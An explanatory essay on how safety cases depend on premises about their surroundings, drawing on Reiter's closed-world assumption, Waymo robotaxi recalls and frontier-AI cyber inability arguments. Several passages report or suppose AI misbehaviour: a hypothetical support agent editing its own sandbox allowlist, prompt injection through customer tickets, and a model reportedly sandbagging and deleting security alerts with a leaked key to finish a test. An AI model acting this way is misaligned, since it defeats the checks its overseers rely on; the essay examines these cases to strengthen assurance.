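# Closed-world assumptions in AI safety cases and how they fail after deployment

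## What a safety case is and how it depends on its surroundings

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated surroundings, together with the evidence for it. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades, and since 2024 developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have begun to adopt the practice.

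A safety case takes some things about the system's surroundings for granted, such as who will use the system and what else it can reach. People often list these things and then reason as if nothing else existed, which computer scientists call a closed-world assumption. This saves a lot of work, and the assumption may well be true on the day the system is approved. It is riskier for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. The list becomes outdated when someone connects a new tool or opens the agent to new users. Sometimes the agent itself finds or creates a way to reach something that isn't on the list.

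### Claims, arguments, evidence and premises

Most authors cite the definition of a safety case in Defence Standard 00-056, which the UK Ministry of Defence applies to the equipment it buys. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's online safety guidance, reproduces it. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that must be valid, persuasive and possible to follow, and must show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". An earlier wording from Adelard, the consultancy that developed a widely used notation for safety arguments, put the evidence before the argument but ended with the same phrase. Under either wording, showing that a system is safe requires stating what it will be used for and where.

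The claim is the statement about safety that the developer wants others to accept. Evidence includes test results, incident records and analyses. The argument is the reasoning for why this evidence is enough to support the claim, and without it a safety case would only be a collection of test reports. A premise is something the developer assumes about the system's surroundings, users, tools or capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses slightly different categories (objectives, arguments, evidence and scope) and includes premises under scope. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

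A safety case claims that a system is safe under certain conditions of use, called its operating context. For an industrial robot, that might be a locked cage and a trained operator. For a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues say, the main elements are who can access the model and in what ways. Often a great many people can use it for almost anything. A context that broad is hard to write down, and the difficulty is a reason to try. The UK government's manual on safety cases for military aircraft includes a checklist for the operating context. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* gives a pattern for systems that depend on one another, in which the safety case claims that system A operates safely given that system B is in a certain configuration. System B's configuration is then a premise of system A's safety case. If the team that owns system B changes that configuration, the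 premise no longer holds, even though nobody has touched system A.

According to the ministry's guidance, ASEMS, a safety claim is only as strong as its assumptions are realistic. ASEMS therefore recommends keeping a separate register of assumptions and having subject experts review it well before anyone writes the final report.

### From reactors to frontier models

Britain first formally required safety cases in its nuclear industry, in 1965. They spread to the North Sea after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Until then regulators had mostly told companies which design rules to follow, and critics thought this gave companies little reason to think about the hazards of their own plants. A safety case makes the company responsible for analysing those hazards. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether this makes plants safer, though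 most practitioners believe in the method. Some critics think it creates false assurance.

In 2024 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopted the Defence Standard's definition of a safety case for use with frontier AI and began a programme to draft safety cases. It noted that two developers had already included the idea in their plans for more dangerous models. Anthropic's plan included what it called "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's included a safety case that a red team (people who attack a system to test it) would have to validate. AISI also said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available at the time.

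*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI developers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In aviation or defence, developers start a safety case during design and keep updating it until the system is scrapped. The paper argues that AI safety cases mostly justify a single decision to deploy, by reporting that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. It draws a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights didn't crash.

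The objection is fair for much of this literature, but it only partly applies to Buhl and colleagues. Their sample safety case is an inability argument, which means it argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. The case allows for one year of expected progress in prompting and supporting software, and for a set amount of further training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new case. This is a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that requires the developer to revise the safety case or stop relying on it.

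Defence practice has a longer list of triggers for revising a safety case. In ASEMS, these include new activities, a changed operating environment, a changed role for the equipment and use beyond the original design intent. If new evidence undermines an argument that reviewers had already accepted, the whole safety case comes into question under the guidance, and the ministry may have to take the system out of service.

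### The closed-world assumption

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the closed-world assumption and was the first to treat it formally. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) starts with an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a clerk will conclude that the flight does not connect those cities, although strictly the clerk knows only that the database has no such entry.

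A smaller example shows the mechanism. A school database has four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. It holds four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Who does not teach B? Ordinary logic returns no names, because the absence of a record that c teaches B does not prove that c doesn't. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is c and d. The rule is that whenever the database gives no proof of a simple positive fact, the system treats the fact as false:

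$$\text{if } DB \nvdash P, \text{ then add } \neg P$$

Leaving negative facts implicit lets a database store fewer facts. Four teachers and three students make twelve pairs, so a database that stored everything would need eight negative facts in addition to its four positive ones, and the imbalance is far greater in larger domains. But Reiter points out that leaving the negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain", so someone who did not know whether a teaches C would not be justified in doing this.

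If we add the record that c teaches B, the answer to the question shrinks from c and d to d alone. This cannot happen in classical logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. Reasoning is non-monotonic if a new fact can make us withdraw an earlier conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes people who reason this way as reserving the right to retract a conclusion when they learn more. All four original records are still correct, and the only mistake was the unwritten assumption that there were no others.

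The closed-world rule can also produce contradictions when the records are only partly informative. Suppose they show that at least one of two accounts leaked a password, but not which. Neither account can be proved responsible, so the rule concludes that neither leaked it, which contradicts the records. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database with no such either-or statements (a Horn database), but security records sometimes contain them.

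### A support agent with five tools

An invented example makes the connection to safety cases. A company runs a customer-support agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks the agent can reach. Two hundred vetted employees use it. The harm at issue is a leak, in which a customer's record reaches someone who should not have it. The safety case fits in six lines:

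1. Top claim: in customer support at this company, the agent is unlikely to leak a customer's record.
2. Route claim: no tool can carry a record out of the company.
3. Tool premise (load-bearing): the agent has five tools, which search the help pages, read tickets, look up orders, draft replies for an employee to send, and close tickets. None of them contacts an outside system.
4. Staff premise (load-bearing): only the 200 vetted employees can give the agent instructions.
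5. Test evidence: in 3,000 test sessions, no draft reply contained another customer's details.
6. Test premise (load-bearing): sessions in real use are like the test sessions.

The argument connecting these lines is that a record can leak through a tool, a person who misuses the agent, or a mistake in a reply, and that the company has dealt with each. A premise is load-bearing if its failure would leave the conclusion unsupported. The premise "The support desk closes at six" is not load-bearing, because the conclusion would still be supported if the desk stayed open until eight.

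The company then adds a sixth tool, a page fetcher, so that the agent can open the parcel-tracking links that customers send in. The agent fetches a page by sending a request to an outside server, and the web address in that request can contain any text, including a name and an order history. The tool premise is now false. The route claim depended on it, so neither the route claim nor the top claim is supported any longer. The staff premise is still true. No record has leaked yet, and perhaps none will, but the company no longer has an argument that none will. As in Reiter's school example, the descriptions of the original five tools are all still accurate.

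Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, separates undercutting defeaters, which leave the evidence too weak or badly matched to its claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is wrong. The page fetcher rebuts the route claim. It also undercuts the test evidence, because all 3,000 sessions ran on an agent with five tools. *Assurance 2.0* gives much the same example, an evaluation against a previous version of a system. The company can fix the test evidence by rerunning the tests on the six-tool agent, but no amount of testing will restore the route claim as written. To repair that part of the case, the company has to restrict the fetcher, say to the sites of two couriers, and then write a new premise and a new argument about what those sites could receive.

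Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, likewise hold that an unresolved defeater leaves its claim, and every claim above it, without support. They also examined a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component ($0.993^7 \approx 0.95$). The support agent's case depends on only three premises. If the company is 95% sure of each, and they are independent, it can be about 86% sure of all three. Barrett and colleagues add that a claim with several separate lines of support might warrant more confidence, but the support agent's case has no separate lines of support.

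### What 3,000 clean sessions establish

Suppose the true share of harmful sessions is $p$. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound on $p$ at 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean sessions, the bound is 0.1% per session. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of a clean run this long would be less than 5%.

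Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that not seeing a side effect in a trial does not show that the drug never causes it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Thoroughness also matters for the support agent. If the company's checkers would notice only half of all misdirected details, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

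*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. At a million sessions a month, an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to 1,000 harmful sessions a month. The real number could be zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is. To lower that limit to one harmful session a month, the company would need three million clean test sessions.

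Two hundred employees would have to open 5,000 sessions each to reach a million, so traffic on that scale almost certainly means that the company has let in other users, perhaps the customers themselves. In that case the test premise has failed, and the 0.1% no longer applies even as an upper bound, because the rule of three covers only sessions drawn from the same pool as the tested ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) separate these two problems and make progress on the one about scale. Instead of marking each test query as passed or failed, they estimate the probability that it produces the bad output. Queries that look harmless often have a small but nonzero probability of doing so. The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test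 and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

That is much more than a pass-fail count can provide. But the derivation assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial release can narrow the gap between the two, though it does not help when usage shifts over time. Better statistics can therefore extend the evidence to more sessions, but the test premise still needs separate support.

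### Three ways a premise fails

A premise can be false from the start. One example is the premise that only the 200 vetted employees can give the agent instructions. The ticket reader feeds the agent text that customers wrote, and language models sometimes obey instructions in the text they read, a weakness known as prompt injection. Anyone able to file a ticket could therefore instruct the agent from its first day. Monitoring the staff list would not have helped, because the list would still have shown the same 200 names. Assigning someone to attack the premise before approval might have helped. ASEMS calls for that kind of challenge, an attempt to refute the evidence and the arguments, throughout a system's life.

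Erosion occurs when a premise that was true at approval becomes false as use, tools, users or capabilities change. The page fetcher is one example, and giving contractors accounts during a busy season is another. Somebody probably approved each of these ordinary changes, but without consulting the safety case. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives a reason to expect more erosion with AI agents. Traditional assurance relies on a fairly stable product, fairly stable evidence and people who manage the changes, and agents make all three less certain. Changes can come too fast for anyone to update the argument by hand, and AI tools may have selected or summarised the evidence.

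Erosion is also the easiest failure to catch, if someone wrote the premise down. A nightly script could compare the agent's actual tools with the five listed in the safety case. This would be a premise monitor, a measurement that operators repeat to check whether a premise still holds. Makers of automated vehicles call such monitors safety performance indicators and tie them to named claims, with thresholds. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a template for recording doubts about a safety case, has a field for the assumptions behind each judgement, so that reviewers can reopen the judgement when the context changes.

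The agent itself can also break a premise. Say an order lookup keeps failing because the sandbox blocks an outside address. The agent has write access to a settings file, so it adds the address to the permitted list and continues. It need not be hostile to do this. The sandbox has been opened within hours, and because no human decided to open it, there is no purchase order or change request that records the change. The agent's own log is also a poor place to look for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent in long use may stop behaving as it did at approval, and calls for monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not depend on the agent's own reports.

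Which of these failures occurred depends partly on how the safety case worded the premise. If it stated that the sandbox blocks outside addresses, the agent made a true premise false, and the failure went unnoticed for hours. If it stated that the agent cannot change the sandbox's settings, the premise was false from the start, and the agent only exposed an error that had gone unnoticed since approval. If nobody wrote the premise down, investigators have to reconstruct what the developer was relying on before they can say when it stopped being true.

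## Robotaxis and the limits of their operating conditions

Robotaxi companies have been writing down the conditions their vehicles can handle for longer than the developers of any other AI system in public use. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market, must also report safety defects to a federal regulator, which publishes the reports. The reports often show when one of Waymo's assumptions failed, to within a few weeks, and who noticed.

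### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including roads, weather, speeds and times of day, in which its developer claims it can drive itself. The international standard for specifying one, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), arranges these conditions in a hierarchy that includes both fixed conditions, such as road types, junctions and signs, and conditions that can change within the hour, such as weather, light, other traffic and the vehicle's network connection. A developer might specify mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in light rain but not in snow, and each of these conditions then becomes a premise of the safety case.

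SAE International, the engineering association whose scale the industry uses, classifies robotaxis as Level 4. A Level 4 vehicle does all the driving inside its domain, and passengers never have to take over. If it fails or reaches the edge of the domain, it has to bring itself to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. If it is only unsure what to do, it will generally stop and ask a remote employee for help.

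Limiting a robotaxi to set operating conditions only works if the vehicle recognises when it is reaching those limits and acts on it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might detect a flooded lane, slow down, and drive into the water anyway. Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. As a stopgap, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its vehicles could go, so that fewer of them would have to respond to a flooded lane.

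Without a driver, there is also nobody to handle what the list leaves out. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry standards concentrate on hazards engineers have already identified and still contain assumptions from vehicles with a human in charge. The ISO standard helps developers write the list, but ISO's late draft, *Road Vehicles* (2022), excludes requirements for monitoring the listed conditions from its scope.

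### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, partly covers this. According to UL, which publishes it, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address but sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each numbered clause has a list of more detailed points, which range from mandatory items to known pitfalls. The committee deliberately left these lists open. According to the scope text on ANSI's web store, they are non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever their vehicle and domain require.

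ANSI/UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to audit the safety case, mainly for completeness and traceability. Koopman notes in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor can work for the same company as the developers, so a lot depends on the developer's honesty. After launch, the main check is a requirement to keep measuring. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), a set of introductory slides, lists the questions the measurements should answer, including whether the assumptions in the safety case are true.

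### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to the standard, found that people were applying the term to almost any statistic. Koopman and Kane (2021) therefore tied it to the safety case in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. The developer starts with a claim, chooses a quantity that bears on it and is measured rather than calculated from theory, and sets a threshold. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians may be good enough or dangerous, depending on what the other sensors catch, so the developer has to work out what miss rate the safety case can tolerate. If the measured value doesn't meet the threshold, the claim is false. Smoothness in corners matters to passengers, but it is a safety performance indicator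 only if a safety claim depends on it.

A claim about what a vehicle does is false if the vehicle does something else, even if nobody is hurt. The developer either missed a way the claim could fail or relied on an assumption that was less true than it seemed, and in both cases the argument needs repair. The individual vehicle may not need to respond. Koopman and Kane point out that if the budget is one incident of some type per 100 million km, a single incident might be within it, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether there are too many.

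Here is an example with an invented budget. The claim is that a vehicle which has stopped for a school bus stays there until the bus folds in its stop arm, the hinged sign on its side. The quantity is the number of illegal passes, and the company allows one per 10 million miles. In October 2025 Waymo's vehicles were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That makes eight million miles in four weeks, so a fleet exactly on budget would average 0.8 illegal passes. If the passes are independent, the chance of three or more is

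$$1 - e^{-0.8}\left(1 + 0.8 + \frac{0.8^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.047$$

One pass in four weeks would be unremarkable, and two would still be plausible (the chance is 55% for at least one and 19% for at least two). Three would be hard to explain as bad luck, so the company could set its threshold at three.

Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure in this case because the fleet meets hardly any school buses in July, so the incident count would stay near zero that month however bad the software was. A rate per school bus encountered would be better.

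A true-or-false indicator also discards some information, since it can refute a claim but can't raise confidence in it after a long period without incidents. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes indicators that raise or lower confidence in a claim by degrees. These would suit rare events, where the count can stay just below the threshold for months.

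### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo designs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a vehicle at a dark signal sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it can go. So many vehicles sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some sat waiting in streets already jammed. The city's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least once emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

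The arrangement depended on requests being rare and mostly independent of one another, a premise that Waymo's account leaves implicit. Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each vehicle sends one request an hour and that an answer takes 30 seconds. On average 25 agents are busy, and if the requests are independent, the number will seldom go above 40. If a power cut makes 700 vehicles send requests within the same minute, each agent has ten to answer. The last vehicle waits five minutes and may have to send another request at the next dark signal.

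Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The premise therefore probably became less reliable as the fleet grew, though Waymo's account doesn't show when it stopped being true. The failure was obvious within hours because stationary robotaxis blocked traffic. A premise monitor that tracked the average waiting time would probably have shown no problem until that Saturday. A more useful monitor would calculate every month how long the queue would get if every vehicle in a city requested confirmation at once.

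This premise has no obvious place in an operational design domain, which describes what one vehicle may meet on the road, not the queue at a remote assistance centre. Even thorough testing of single vehicles at dark signals would not have exposed the problem. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Stopping can also cause trouble when many vehicles do it. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may mean moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult for a system that treats each one as independent.

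Waymo's product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so vehicles that reach dark signals don't need to ask for remote help. That removes one reason for many vehicles to ask at once, but an earthquake would be another. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it forecasts demand for remote help and can add staff to match. Outsiders have little way to check this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a US senator's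 questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff step in.

### School buses

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its vehicles out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the update, the software would sometimes determine that a vehicle waiting for a stopped school bus was in the bus's way, and the vehicle would drive past the flashing lights. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and added that the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. On that account, the change to the prediction software made an assumption about the older feature false.

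The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October, Waymo engineers looking into a rise in illegal passes found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix on every affected vehicle, and in December it formally recalled all 3,067. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations dated between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

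Twelve citations is far over the budget in the worked example, which allows about 1.4 for the 14 million miles driven in those seven weeks. If the citations had been evenly spaced, the third would have come around 4 October and tripped the indicator. Waymo was evidently tracking some such rate, and the tracking worked. The regulator was relying on the news, and opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about the 22 September case in Atlanta.

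Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. In late November, NHTSA emailed Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), citing the Austin school district's count of 19 illegal passes and asking whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district wanted. Waymo declined. It said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

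On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, reconstructed these events from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix could not have prevented this, because a different premise had failed, namely that the remote agent gives the right answer. There may be further causes, because Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine illegal passes since May 2025, three months before the faulty update.

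In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding against the company. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is some evidence of improvement, although police do not cite every illegal pass and schools close for the summer.

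Whether a fix appears to have worked depends on which claim the indicator tracks. A count of passes caused by the August update might well have dropped to zero in November, making the problem look solved, while the total number of illegal passes kept rising. The cameras on Austin's buses provided that total independently of Waymo.

### Closed freeway lanes

When a premise of its safety case fails and no fix is ready, a robotaxi company can limit the conditions in which its vehicles operate. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, and in June it filed a recall covering 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the filing described more than a dozen such incidents and that freeway rides resumed later in the year.

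Waymo's vehicles then entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company counted eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling the incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

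Deleting freeways from the list is crude but quick and easy to verify. Putting them back is harder because it requires evidence that the vehicles now recognise closed lanes, and the return to freeways earlier in the year evidently came too soon. California now wants proof that the vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction.

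### A good average and a false premise

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. In the statement announcing the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to The Robot Report. These are the company's own comparisons, but even if they are exactly right, they don't contradict anything above.

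The illegal passes that Waymo listed in its recall led to no collisions, so they don't affect its crash rate, and even one collision would barely have changed it. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's vehicles had five. A sixth crash, at a school bus, would lower the reduction in serious crashes from 95% to 94%. The overall safety record would remain excellent even though the claim that the vehicles stay stopped for school buses was false.

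The comparison with human drivers is a reasonable argument for keeping the vehicles on the road while engineers work on the problem, but it doesn't repair the claim about school buses. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, one was a Waymo and five were ordinary passenger vehicles. If Waymo had suspended service at school times, some of its passengers would have travelled in cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall.

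In conference slides, Koopman (2024) lists as one requirement for safety that a vehicle show no behaviour that would justify a recall, even if its net risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that a lower total risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, passengers might be safer while children at bus stops are in more danger, and a single crash rate for the whole fleet would not reveal this. An average also comes mostly from ordinary days, so it is weak evidence of how robotaxis will perform when an entire city loses power.

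## The argument that a model cannot mount serious cyberattacks, and a plan to keep it current

Robotaxi companies argue that their vehicles behave safely under certain conditions. Until 2026, developers of frontier models mostly relied on a simpler argument about cyberattacks, which was that their models weren't capable enough to help an attacker much. If that is true, the developer needs no safeguards, and it hardly matters who uses the model or what they ask for. But developers are working to make their models more capable, so an inability argument is unlikely to last.

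### From the top claim to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument in full for cyber risk, as a template that developers can complete for their own models. It runs from a broad claim down to a test result:

1. Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. This is true both of conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and of novel attacks that AI might make possible.
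3. For conventional attacks, the model gives no dangerous help in any of the developer's risk models. A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert" (say, a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spare) looks for software flaws in critical national infrastructure and tries to exploit them.
4. Even with the model's help, this person performs worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience, on two sets of proxy tasks. One set is about finding flaws and the other about exploiting them.
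5. In tests on both sets, the model scored below the apprentice threshold.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. They are easy to grade because success depends only on whether the player retrieved the string.

Goemans and colleagues have developers begin with the easiest attacks. They reason that if the model can't raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice, it is unlikely to be dangerous anywhere else. That may not follow if a model is more useful to people who already have some skill. *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex gave a notable boost particularly to moderately skilled operators.

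Nobody can write tests in advance for novel attacks, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could occur before the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them, because other people have copies.

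### What a low score has to mean

A test score shows the least a model can do, but an inability argument depends on the most it can do. To base the argument on test scores, the developer has to assume that the testers drew out the model's full ability. That requires testers to try at least as hard as an attacker would, using good prompts, extra training, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, run commands and try again). Goemans and colleagues advise testers to continue until further effort brings little improvement.

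The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had seen that model sometimes sandbag on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. Apollo also warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on inability.

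The second premise is that the proxy tasks are no harder than the real attack. If they are harder, a model could fail the test and still succeed against a real target. In one of OpenAI's practice networks, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. OpenAI had not intended this route and closed it, after which the model failed the scenario. But real companies also leave keys in log files, so in this respect the repaired test is harder than some real networks. In other respects OpenAI's tests are easier, because they have no defenders who might notice and interrupt the attack, and it is hard to know which error is larger.

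The third premise is that no better tools or scaffolding will arrive after the tests. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards and software sites to see what people are adding to similar models. They admit that this picture is incomplete, since some attackers keep their improvements secret and a state might train a model on its own private collection of software flaws. They therefore propose setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that a moderate improvement in tools does not make the model dangerous.

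Lower prices can have the same effect as better tools. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. Suppose an equally good model went on public sale at $5 per million tokens. The template's data analyst, with $1,000, could afford two full attempts at this network and would have a 51% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. If the price halved, the analyst could afford four attempts, and the chance would rise to 76% with no change to the model or the tools.

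Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they give no evidence for some smaller premises, such as the premise that they have identified every important reason a test might understate a model's ability. A less obvious premise is that the attacker is human, as in every risk model in the template. The paper mentions AI systems that attack on their own initiative, but only as a speculative possibility for future research, so a developer who completed the template as written would make no claim about them.

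### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a way to keep arguments like this one up to date and demonstrates it on a cyber template. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's main parts. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can check and links its claims to safety performance indicators like those that makers of automated vehicles use. A management system keeps the claims consistent with the current state of the AI system and supports revisions when something changes. Revision is semi-automated, so people still make some of the decisions.

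Lee and colleagues develop the idea into a general pattern for systems that change often. To argue that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update, the developer shows that the update went through a formal approval process, that safety scores did not fall significantly from the previous version, and that the indicators are still within limits set in advance.

The fixed limits matter more than the comparison with the previous version because they would catch a series of small losses. On a test with 100 questions, a drop of two points is well within the noise, so ten updates in a row could each lose two points and pass the comparison, leaving the system 20 points worse.

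### One new tool, from signal to revised claim

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer has released a model based on an inability argument. The developer's test of skill at finding software flaws has 100 challenges, of which apprentices typically solve 40. Before release, the best agent testers could build on the model solved 24. The developer claims that no publicly available tool or scaffolding brings the model up to apprentice level.

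The developer first has to decide which score would count against the claim. A threshold of 40 is too high, because an agent that can solve 40% of such tasks could score lower by chance. If the challenges are a random sample of those tasks, that agent would score 31 or lower only about 4% of the time. A score of 31 or lower is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent is below apprentice level, so the developer sets the threshold at 32.

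Three months later someone publishes a free debugging tool for AI agents, and other models' scores jump on a public leaderboard. The employee assigned to watch the leaderboard notices and adds the tool to the developer's own test agent. The agent now solves 43 challenges, which trips the indicator.

The software marks the claim about the test score as violated and follows the links upwards. That score supported the claim that the data analyst stays below apprentice level, which supported the claim about conventional attacks, which supported the top claim, so all three lose their support. The claim about phishing emails depends on a separate test, so it stands for now, but someone should check whether the new tool also helps with phishing.

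Once the software shows that the old argument has failed, people have to decide what to do. They could run more challenges in case 43 was a lucky score, but the developer has the burden of proof, so the claim remains unsupported until the results come in. They can't recall the tool, because it belongs to someone else. They could withdraw the model, or keep selling it and block requests that look like hacking. If they block requests, the safety case has to claim that the safeguards stop attackers. That claim has its own premises and requires different evidence, which the software can't supply.

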